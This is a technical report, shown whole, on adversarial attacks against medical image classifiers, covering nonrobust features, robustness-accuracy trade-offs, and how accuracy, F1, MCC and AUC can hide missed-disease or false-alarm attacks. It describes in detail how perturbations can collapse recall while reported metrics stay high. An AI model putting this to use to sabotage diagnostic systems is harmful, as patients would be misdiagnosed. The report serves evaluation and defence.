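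A clean accuracy of 96% would allow a robust accuracy of up to 76%, while 99.9% would allow only 1.9%. More training data wouldn't raise these limits, since the theorem covers every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution. But the theorem assumes this particular distribution and a perturbation budget of at least 2η, so it may not apply to medical images.

### Nonrobust features in medical images

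Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones nonrobust. In an image, a robust feature still indicates the right class after a small adversarial change, as the outline of an organ might. A nonrobust feature is a pattern that predicts the class on clean images, but a small adversarial change can make it indicate another class. These patterns generally look like noise to people.

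Mouton and colleagues tested whether medical images contain nonrobust features that are useful for diagnosis. They borrowed a method that Ilyas and colleagues had used on everyday photographs in 2019, and applied it to five datasets:

1. They trained a network in the standard way on the original training images.
2. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a target class at random and used 100 steps of PGD, with ε = 4/255, to make the network predict that class.
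3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with wrong labels.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original, unaltered test images with the correct labels.

Robust features did not help a network learn the new labels, because the labels no longer matched what the images visibly showed. A network that did better than chance on the real test set must have learned the nonrobust features.

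On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays, the new network reached a balanced accuracy of 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. On PathMNIST, which has nine tissue types, it reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. A network can therefore score respectably on clean pneumonia images using patterns that no radiologist would recognise.

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to rely mainly on robust features. They used TRADES, the form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues derived from their error decomposition. Its training loss is the usual loss on the original image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and attacked images. The table gives balanced accuracy for these networks before and after AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

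| Dataset | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-ray) | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST (CT) | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 74.75% | 64.79% |

On PneumoniaMNIST, the adversarially trained network beat the nonrobust-only network by just two points on clean images. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network kept a balanced accuracy of 73.85%, while the nonrobust-only network and the networks with standard training fell to essentially zero. Clean AUC showed the same overall pattern as clean balanced accuracy, so it would have been no better at warning of this collapse.

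Standard training gave the best clean results on all five datasets. Its balanced accuracy was 88.55% on PathMNIST and 82.90% on OctMNIST, 12 and 10 points above the adversarially trained networks. But adversarial training helped on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST when the test images had ordinary defects such as blur, noise or changed contrast. On OctMNIST images with these defects, the network with standard training averaged 27.72% and the adversarially trained one 60.90%.

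These experiments used one convolutional architecture, trained from scratch on small images that lack much of the fine detail a radiologist relies on. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends with larger images and vision transformers but didn't test either.

Nonrobust features also don't explain every successful attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four extra copies of a photograph classifier from different random starting weights. They checked whether an image altered to fool the original network also changed the copies' average output. If it did, the attack had probably changed a feature that all the networks had learned from the data; otherwise, it had exploited a flaw specific to the original network, which they call an adversarial bug.

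A sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs when the perturbations were small, but most used nonrobust features when the perturbations were larger. Bugs also seem to be fragile. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made images that fooled one network but not its copies, and flipping, cropping or slightly rotating these images restored the correct answer about 86% of the time. With images from an ordinary PGD attack, the wrong answer persisted about 95% of the time.

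Both weaknesses add to the boundary error, but removing them affects accuracy differently. Removing nonrobust features takes away useful information. A blind spot is more like the weights on the black border, and removing it may not reduce accuracy.

### Does accuracy have to cost robustness?

The decomposition shows that good clean metrics don't guarantee robustness. The stronger claim that a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust depends on the data, and researchers still disagree about it. If that claim held, clean accuracy would be more informative about robustness. For example, if hospital scans followed the Tsipras distribution, a clean accuracy of 99% would prove that robust accuracy was at most 19%.

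Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off isn't inherent. They start from a simple geometric fact. Suppose every diseased image is at least 2*r* away from every healthy one, and classify each new image by whichever class is nearer:

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \text{healthy}) - \text{dist}(x, \text{diseased})}{2r}.$$

For a diseased patient's own image, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2*r*, so *f* is at least 1. An attacker who moves the image by less than *r* changes each distance by less than *r*, so *f* stays above 0 and the diagnosis stays correct. The same argument works for healthy patients. This classifier therefore has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy for any budget below *r*.

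Yang and colleagues then measured the gap between classes in four standard image sets, using the max norm and leaving out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

| Images | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
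| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Every gap between classes is more than twice the usual perturbation budget, as the argument requires. The stripes in Zhang and colleagues' example touch, so there is no gap between them. The Tsipras distribution also fails the condition, because its random features are unbounded and its two classes overlap.

A gap between the images in a dataset is weak evidence of a gap between the classes. In a sample of 50,000 patients from the Tsipras distribution with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different diagnoses would typically be more than 4 apart in the max norm, about 70 times the budget of 0.06. This is because, with so many noisy features, almost any two patients differ a lot in at least one of them. The classes would look well separated by the test that Yang and colleagues applied, yet the theorem shows that no classifier can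 be both very accurate and robust on new patients from this distribution.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a finite sample don't prove that the underlying classes are separate. They expect near-identical images from different classes to be too rare to matter. That assumption is reasonable for photographs of dogs and frogs but less convincing for borderline moles. None of their four datasets was medical.

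Their experiments support the narrower point that current training methods are partly to blame. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under attack of about 93% on its training images but only 43.51% on test images, so much of its robustness didn't carry over to new images. On SVHN, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. If the trade-off were the only factor, improving one would have worsened the other. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

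The same experiments include another pair of networks with nearly the same clean accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, a network with standard training had a clean accuracy of 93.47%, and one trained to behave more like a linear function around each training image had 93.44%. Under a ten-step PGD attack, their accuracies were 7.89% and 52.62%. A stronger attack might lower the second figure.

The latest theoretical work is also more optimistic than the Tsipras theorem. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the most robust possible classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. They prove that the two decision boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, where ε is the perturbation budget, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The most robust classifier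 therefore approaches the most accurate one as the budget shrinks.

Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for simple classifiers and describe the Tsipras result as one about linear classifiers, but the proof above does not require the classifier to be linear. The two theorems are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix a smooth distribution and let ε shrink, while the Tsipras cap applies when ε is large enough to reverse the weak features. The practical question is how large a realistic budget is relative to the small differences that a diagnosis depends on.

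The new theorem is also far from a practical guarantee. Its version for finite data requires a number of training examples that grows as ε^(−*Cd*), where *d* is the number of pixels and *C* is between 1.5 and 3. For a 32 by 32 greyscale image and ε = 4/255, that number has more than 2,700 digits.

Flexible classifiers may make robustness possible, but standard training doesn't make them robust. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, the least complex of the networks with standard training, which had five layers, was the most robust on X-rays, skin images and retinal scans.

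In practice, robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture.

| Images and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean difference from standard networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points |
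| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points |

Only two of the robust networks beat their standard counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The averages are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half of the comparisons and took the standard accuracies from other people's training runs.

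A developer can also trade clean accuracy for robustness within a single method. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the TRADES penalty from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72% and accuracy under PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. On the much easier MNIST digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the size of the loss depends on the task.

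The medical evidence is mixed as well. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, found that ordinary adversarial training significantly lowered AUC on two smaller datasets, of knee MRI and lung CT scans. The loss was smaller on 191,027 chest X-rays. When they used dual batch normalisation, which gives the network separate normalising layers for clean and attacked images, AUC, sensitivity and specificity didn't differ significantly from those of a network with standard training.

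There were exceptions. Adversarial training still made pneumonia detection less accurate, perhaps because only 2.4% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. On 22,433 X-rays from another source, the network with dual normalisation did slightly worse than the standard one at detecting an enlarged heart and two other conditions. A hospital would also have to choose one set of layers without knowing which images an attacker had altered, so it couldn't get both the high clean AUC and the robustness if they depend on different sets.

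Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried dual normalisation on their kidney cancer ResNet. Its clean AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.960 after standard training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Dual normalisation protected the model well against PGD, but no better than ordinary adversarial training, which reduced clean AUC even less. On this task, the model became robust to PGD with little measured loss of clean AUC, although the test set was too small to rule out a real loss of a point or two.

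## Accuracy, recall, precision and F1 under attack

The boundary error counts every correct diagnosis that an attacker can overturn, whether the patient is diseased or healthy. Accuracy also falls by the same amount in either case, but the effect on recall, precision and F1 depends on which patients are attacked. In the running example, overturning 162 correct diagnoses lowers accuracy from 0.94 to 0.78 whichever patients the attacker picks. F1 falls to 0.14 if all 162 are diseased and to 0.62 if all are healthy.

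### The new confusion matrix

Suppose an attack flips a fraction *a* of the true positives to negative and a fraction *b* of the true negatives to positive. The attacker leaves alone the patients whom the classifier already gets wrong. The four counts become:

| | Called positive | Called negative |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | (1 − *a*)TP | FN + *a*TP |
| Healthy | FP + *b*TN | (1 − *b*)TN |

A missed-disease attack has *b* = 0, and a false-alarm attack has *a* = 0. These counts depend only on which side of the threshold each score is on. Lowering a diseased patient's score from 0.9 to 0.19 therefore changes them by the same amount as lowering it to 0.01, but the two changes can affect AUC differently.

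Write *r* and *s* for the clean recall and specificity, and *r*′ and *s*′ for the attacked ones. Then

$$r' = (1-a)\,r \qquad s' = (1-b)\,s.$$

The other three metrics mix the two kinds of error, in proportions that depend on the prevalence, π:

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r' + (1-\pi)s'$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r'}{\pi r' + (1-\pi)(1-s')}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2r'}{1 + r' + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}(1-s')}.$$

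The values *a* = 1 − *r*′/*r* and *b* = 1 − *s*′/*s* can be calculated from recall and specificity before and after the attack. Accuracy alone is not enough, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

The two fractions can differ considerably. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an attack with ε = 0.021 on a three-class chest-image classifier. Accuracy fell from 78% to 42% on normal patients, from 100% to 72% on COVID-19 patients and from 90% to 70% on patients with other pneumonias. The attack therefore flipped at least 46%, 28% and 22% of the correct diagnoses in the three groups, respectively. The classifier also labelled 13 COVID-19 patients as having another pneumonia. A classifier that only reports disease or no disease can't make that mistake, so three-class results don't translate directly into *a* and *b*.

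### A missed-disease attack and a false-alarm attack

The table applies each attack to the 1,000 patients in the running example, with a 90% success rate.

| | Clean | Missed-disease, *a* = 0.9 | False-alarm, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 18 | 180 |
| False negatives | 20 | 182 | 20 |
| False positives | 40 | 40 | 724 |
| True negatives | 760 | 760 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
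| Recall | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Under the missed-disease attack, the classifier detects only 18 of 200 diseased patients, yet its accuracy is 0.78. Such an attack can't lower accuracy by more than π*r*, the prevalence times the clean recall, which is 0.18 here. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, the same recall and specificity give a clean accuracy of 0.9495. An attack that hid every case would lower it to 0.9405, a change most readers of a results table would ignore.

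Precision also falls more slowly than recall. If the attacker flips half of the true positives (*a* = 0.5), recall halves to 0.45, but precision falls only from 0.82 to 0.69, and F1 falls to 0.55. Precision depends on the ratio of true positives to false positives, which the attack changes from 180:40 to 90:40. If the classifier had no false positives, precision would stay at 1 until the attacker flipped the last true positive.

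Recall doesn't change under the false-alarm attack, because the attacker never alters a diseased patient's input. A developer who reports only recall, perhaps because missing a disease seems the worst error, would record no damage while the classifier called 724 of 800 healthy patients positive. Accuracy falls much more under this attack than under the missed-disease attack because healthy patients are the majority. At a prevalence of 60%, the missed-disease attack would lower accuracy more, from 0.92 to 0.43 with *a* = 0.9.

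Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack*, carried out a one-sided attack of this kind on a classifier for COVID-19 in CT images. Its clean accuracy was 76.27%. They applied FGSM only to images without COVID-19, and accuracy on those images, which is the specificity, fell from 80% to 0% as they raised ε. (They judged the change invisible at ε = 0.1 but visible at 0.3.)

Li and Liu reported accuracy and AUC but not F1, which can be estimated. If the test set had the same share of COVID-19 images as their collection (47%), recall under attack was about 0.72 and F1 fell from about 0.74 to 0.50. The attacked classifier misclassified every image without COVID-19, though an F1 of 0.50 might suggest it was only mediocre.

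### The same false-alarm attack at 60% prevalence

Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, and the classifier's clean recall and specificity are still 0.90 and 0.95. It starts with 540 true positives, 60 false negatives, 20 false positives and 380 true negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.93. A false-alarm attack with *b* = 0.9 leaves only 38 true negatives and raises the false positives to 362:

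$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 540}{2 \times 540 + 362 + 60} = 0.72.$$

Specificity is 0.095, as it was at 20% prevalence, where the same attack gave an F1 of 0.33. The classifier wrongly calls the same share of healthy patients positive in both test sets. F1 differs only because its formula multiplies that share by (1 − π)/π, which is 4 at a prevalence of 20% and two-thirds at 60%.

Even a perfect false-alarm attack can't push F1 below a certain point. Setting *s*′ to 0 in the formula gives

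$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{1 + \pi r},$$

which is 0.31 at 20% prevalence and 0.70 at 60%. On the second test set, no false-alarm attack of any strength could lower this classifier's F1 below 0.70. A missed-disease attack can take F1 all the way to 0 at any prevalence.

One remedy is to compute F1 at a fixed reference prevalence, regardless of the prevalence in the test set. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, calls this calibrated F1, though the term is unrelated to the calibration of predicted probabilities. The calculation replaces the ratio (1 − π)/π with its value at the reference prevalence. With a reference of 20%, both false-alarm examples have an F1 of 0.33. This makes results from different hospitals comparable, but someone still has to choose the reference, and a high one would make F1 misleadingly high again.

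### Scores that need no information about the patient

An F1 of 0.72 looks respectable until one asks what a program could score without looking at the patients. If a program gives everyone the majority label, its accuracy equals the majority's share. If it calls everyone positive, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \pi \times 1}{\pi + 1} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

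A useful classifier should beat these values, but an attack can push its scores below them.

No other strategy that ignores the patients has a higher expected F1. Suppose a program picks *c* of *n* patients at random and calls them positive. On average, *c*π of them have the disease. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of patients called positive plus the number with the disease, or *c* + *n*π. The expected F1 is therefore

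$$\frac{2c\pi}{c + n\pi},$$

which grows with *c* and is largest when the program calls everyone positive. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves the equivalent result for a classifier that gives every case the same score. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) extends the idea to many other metrics and finds that the best guesser often gives everyone the same label.

Some papers use a baseline that is easier to beat. *MoVa* (2025), on classifying moral values in text, compares its models with a program that randomly labels texts positive at the rate positives occur in the data. Setting *c* = *n*π in the formula shows that this program's F1 is π. For one of the paper's tasks, the random program scores 0.19, while calling every text positive would score 0.32.

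The gap between these baselines matters in PneumoniaMNIST, the set of children's chest X-rays used in the experiments on nonrobust features. *MedMNIST v2* describes its test set as the held-out set of an earlier collection. *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence* reports that this held-out set has 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 without. The prevalence is therefore 62.5%, which *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* also reports for PneumoniaMNIST.

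| Test set | Prevalence | Accuracy floor | F1 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening example | 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Running example | 20% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Balanced classes | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Second example | 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 62.5% | 0.625 | 0.77 |

A program that labelled every X-ray as pneumonia would have an F1 of 0.77 on the PneumoniaMNIST test set. It would score 0.85 on the training and validation images, 74.2% of which show pneumonia, and 0.68 on the pneumonia paper's external test set, where 97 of the 190 X-rays show pneumonia.

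Comparing attacked metrics with their floors reveals all three collapses in the worked examples. The missed-disease attack lowers accuracy to 0.78, below the floor of 0.80. The false-alarm attack lowers F1 to 0.326 at 20% prevalence, where the floor is 0.333, and to 0.72 at 60%, where the floor is 0.75. But a classifier above the floor can still be dangerous. With *a* = 0.5, the running example has an accuracy of 0.85, above the floor of 0.80, yet misses more than half of the diseased patients.

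### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, has a baseline of 0.5 at every prevalence, because a program that gives everyone the same label scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{\text{TP}\times\text{TN} - \text{FP}\times\text{FN}}{\sqrt{(\text{TP}+\text{FP})(\text{TP}+\text{FN})(\text{TN}+\text{FP})(\text{TN}+\text{FN})}}.$$

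The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth and −1 if every prediction is wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because accuracy and F1 can be inflated, especially on imbalanced data. MCC is high only if the classifier does well on all four counts in the confusion matrix.

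| | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 20% prevalence | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Missed-disease, *a* = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| False-alarm, *b* = 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Clean, 60% prevalence | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| False-alarm, *b* = 0.9, 60% prevalence | 0.095 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.72 |

MCC and balanced accuracy reveal every collapse in the table, including the one in which F1 is 0.72. Specificity reveals the false-alarm attacks but stays at 0.95 under the missed-disease attack.

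Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC to balanced accuracy as well. For detecting a collapse under attack, the choice matters less than the title suggests. If *q* is the share of patients called positive, the formula for MCC simplifies to

$$\text{MCC} = (r' + s' - 1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

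Balanced accuracy is above 0.5 and MCC is above 0 exactly when *r*′ + *s*′ − 1 is positive, so both metrics show whether a classifier is better than guessing. However, MCC also depends on prevalence, while balanced accuracy doesn't. With only 20 diseased patients in 1,000, the example classifier's clean MCC would be 0.48, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.925. A low MCC alone is therefore not a sign of an attack. This isn't a problem when comparing clean and attacked results for the same patients, because the prevalence doesn't change.

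Neither metric shows whether the errors are missed cases or false alarms. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network that Mouton and colleagues tested on PneumoniaMNIST had a balanced accuracy of 73.85%. That could mean a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.58, with an F1 of 0.84, or the reverse, with an F1 of 0.70. *In-Pero*, a paper on predicting where proteins are found in cells, recommends balanced accuracy for unbalanced data when both classes matter equally. In diagnosis one class usually matters more, so recall and specificity should be reported alongside any combined score.

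When an attacker perturbs everyone's inputs and succeeds often enough, the classifier does much worse than guessing. With *a* = *b* = 0.9 in the running example, the attack would show up in almost any metric: accuracy is 0.09, F1 is 0.04 and MCC is −0.75.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) trained classifiers to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, using a dataset with 13,779 infected cells and the same number of uninfected ones. The accuracy of one small convolutional network, MobileNetV3, fell from 96.26% on clean images to 0.00% under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.03.

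Hasan and colleagues point out that the attack inverted every prediction, whereas random guessing would have scored about 50%. Their test procedure skips cells that the classifier misclassifies without an attack, so a score of 0.00% means *a* = *b* = 1. Recall, specificity and F1 are all 0, and MCC is −1.

### An AI-image detector whose F1 rose as ε grew

A non-medical experiment shows, with real counts, how misleading F1 can be. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures*, trained a ResNet to distinguish natural images from AI-generated ones and tested it on 8,000 of each. Natural images were the positive class, so recall is the share of natural images recognised as natural, and specificity is the share of AI-generated images detected. The specificity and MCC figures below come from their published confusion matrices.

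| Attack | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.066 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.065 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.065 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.008 | 0.52 | −0.40 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.33 |
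| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.000 | 0.58 | −0.32 |

As the FGSM budget grew from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.05, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.66, while accuracy stayed near the 0.50 expected from guessing. The detector got no better at catching AI-generated images, identifying about 530 of 8,000 at the smallest budget and 520 at the largest. Yumlembam and colleagues attribute the rise in F1 to higher recall, because the share of images the detector labelled natural grew from 88% to 94%.

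Half of the images were natural, so the F1 floor is 0.667, and every attacked F1 in the table is below it. The F1 of a detector that calls nearly everything natural moves towards that value, so it can rise as the detector becomes less discriminating. This detector scored exactly its floor in another test, which involved no attack. The test mixed real photographs with unaltered images from StyleGAN3, a generator absent from the detector's training data, and the detector called all 2,598 images natural. The photographs made up 45.34% of that set, so the floor, 2π/(1 + π), is 0.624, which is the F1 that Yumlembam and colleagues report. MCC is undefined here because its formula divides by zero when a detector calls nothing AI-generated.

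The rise in accuracy also suggests that the attacks missed the worst perturbations. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't do less damage as ε grows. The detector's true robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 is therefore at most the 0.35 measured under PGD at ε = 0.01.

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. The detector is meant to find AI-generated images, so those would be a natural choice. If they are the positive class, its F1 at the largest FGSM budget is 0.12 instead of 0.66, calculated from the same 16,000 decisions. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and MCC are the same whichever class is positive.

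## AUC under attack

Accuracy, F1 and MCC change only when an attack pushes a score across the operating threshold. AUC does not depend on the threshold and changes only when a diseased patient's score crosses a healthy patient's. An attack can therefore make the classifier miss every case of disease while the AUC stays the same. It can also lower the AUC without changing any diagnosis.

Three diseased and three healthy patients form nine diseased-healthy pairs. AUC is the share of those pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score.

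| Change | Diseased scores | Healthy scores | Recall | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All log-odds lowered by 4 | 0.14, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diseased lowered to 0.19 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diseased lowered to 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
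| Order reversed | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering every patient's log-odds by the same amount keeps the patients in the same order, so all nine pairs stay correct even though the classifier now misses every case. Any other change that preserves the order also leaves AUC unchanged.

An attacker can produce a uniform shift like this in a linear classifier by adding one fixed noise pattern to every image. The log-odds then move by the same amount for every patient, apart from the effect of pixels that are already fully black or white. For the 50,176-pixel linear classifier from the beginning of the report, a budget of 4/255 allows a shift of up to 3.9, which could make recall collapse while leaving AUC unchanged. Deep networks aren't linear, so a fixed pattern usually also changes how they rank patients.

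Lowering the scores of diseased cases to 0.19 or to 0.01 gives the same confusion matrix, but AUC is 1 at 0.19 and 0 at 0.01.

### The range of AUC for a given confusion matrix

The clean counts in the running example put AUC between 0.855 and 0.995. The same reasoning works for any recall *r* and specificity *s*. A share *rs* of the pairs is certainly in the right order, a share (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) is certainly in the wrong order, and the rest are undecided because both patients are on the same side of the threshold. Therefore

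$$rs \;\leq\; \text{AUC} \;\leq\; 1-(1-r)(1-s).$$

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) uses the ROC curve to explain the limits on AUC. The curve has to pass through the point for the chosen threshold. The area is smallest when the curve stays close to the axes for as long as possible and largest when it rises as early as possible.

The table applies the formula to the attacks on the 1,000 patients in the running example.

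| | Recall | Specificity | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.995 |
| Missed-disease, *a* = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm, *b* = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Both, *a* = *b* = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

After the missed-disease attack, 87% of the pairs are undecided, nearly all because both patients are below the threshold. A developer could truthfully report an AUC of 0.95 for this classifier while it missed 182 of 200 diseased patients.

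The range of possible AUC values is much narrower when the attack succeeds on every input. Recall and specificity are then both 0, so AUC must also be 0, as it is for the malaria classifier whose accuracy fell to 0.00% under PGD.

Starting from the clean row, an attacker could lower AUC from 0.995 to 0.855 without changing any diagnosis, by reordering patients' scores on each side of the threshold. Accuracy, recall, precision and F1 would therefore stay the same.

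### Worst-case AUC

Because AUC compares patients with each other, finding the most harmful set of perturbations might seem to require considering all 160,000 pairs together. It doesn't, provided that the classifier gives each patient one score that depends only on that patient's image, and that each image has its own perturbation budget. Lowering a diseased patient's score can never repair a pair, and neither can raising a healthy patient's. The attacker should therefore push each diseased score to its minimum within the budget and each healthy score to its maximum:

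$$\text{AUC}_{\text{worst}} = \Pr\big[s^{\min}_{\text{diseased}} > s^{\max}_{\text{healthy}}\big],$$

with ties counting half as usual.

*Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) uses the same calculation for a different purpose. It gives each patient a range of plausible risks instead of a single score. Its lower AUC compares the bottom of each positive patient's range with the top of each negative patient's range. If the ranges contained the scores an attacker could reach, this lower AUC would be the worst-case AUC.

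Suppose an attacker can shift each of the six patients' log-odds by up to a fixed amount, in either direction.

| Largest shift | Diseased scores | Healthy scores | Recall | Specificity | Worst-case AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.77, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.32, 0.23, 0.13 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.17 | 0.57, 0.45, 0.28 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
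| 2.6 | 0.40, 0.23, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.41 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

A shift of 1 turns two of the three healthy patients into false alarms without changing AUC. As the shift grows from 2 to 2.6, AUC drops from 0.33 to 0, while recall and specificity stay the same. Neither AUC nor the pair of recall and specificity consistently shows the damage first.

The patient-by-patient shortcut fails if the attacker has to use the same noise pattern on every image, because the best pattern for one patient may work poorly for another. It can also fail for the pooled AUC in the kidney cancer experiment, where each image had three scores and the perturbation that most lowered the correct subtype's score might not be the one that most raised a wrong subtype's.

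Many attacks aim only to change the predicted label, and some stop as soon as they succeed. That is enough to measure accuracy under attack but not worst-case AUC. In the running example, suppose the clean AUC is 0.995, its highest possible value, and a missed-disease attack flips 162 of the 180 true positives, reducing recall to 0.09. If the attack stops with each flipped patient's score at 0.19, above the scores of all the healthy patients called negative, AUC is still 0.95. If it continues until the flipped patients' scores are below everyone else's, AUC falls to 0.185.

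An attack that returns the original image whenever it fails to flip the label has a similar problem. If the decision threshold is below 0.25, lowering a diseased patient's score from 0.9 to 0.25 doesn't cause a missed diagnosis, but it may rank that patient below some healthy ones. To measure worst-case AUC, the attack should use its full budget on every patient, including those the classifier already gets wrong, and keep the lowest score it finds for each diseased patient and the highest for each healthy one.

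### AUC near 0 and AUC near 0.5

An AUC near 0 means that in nearly every pair of one diseased and one healthy patient, the classifier gives the healthy patient the higher score. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 and almost never one near 0. With 200 diseased and 800 healthy patients, they would give an AUC between about 0.455 and 0.545 in 95% of test sets.

An attacker who wants to reverse the ranking has to push the scores of diseased and healthy patients in opposite directions, which requires knowing who is diseased. Researchers normally give the attack the true labels. An attacker without them could use the classifier's predictions on the clean images, which are right for 94% of patients in the running example. The stomach cancer ResNet's AUC of 0.000 is a reversal of this kind.

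Reversed scores still separate the two groups perfectly, so subtracting each one from 1 would restore an AUC of 1. The hospital can't use this as a defence because it doesn't know which images have been altered, and would reverse the correct scores of unaltered images. The attacker could also respond by pushing the scores the other way.

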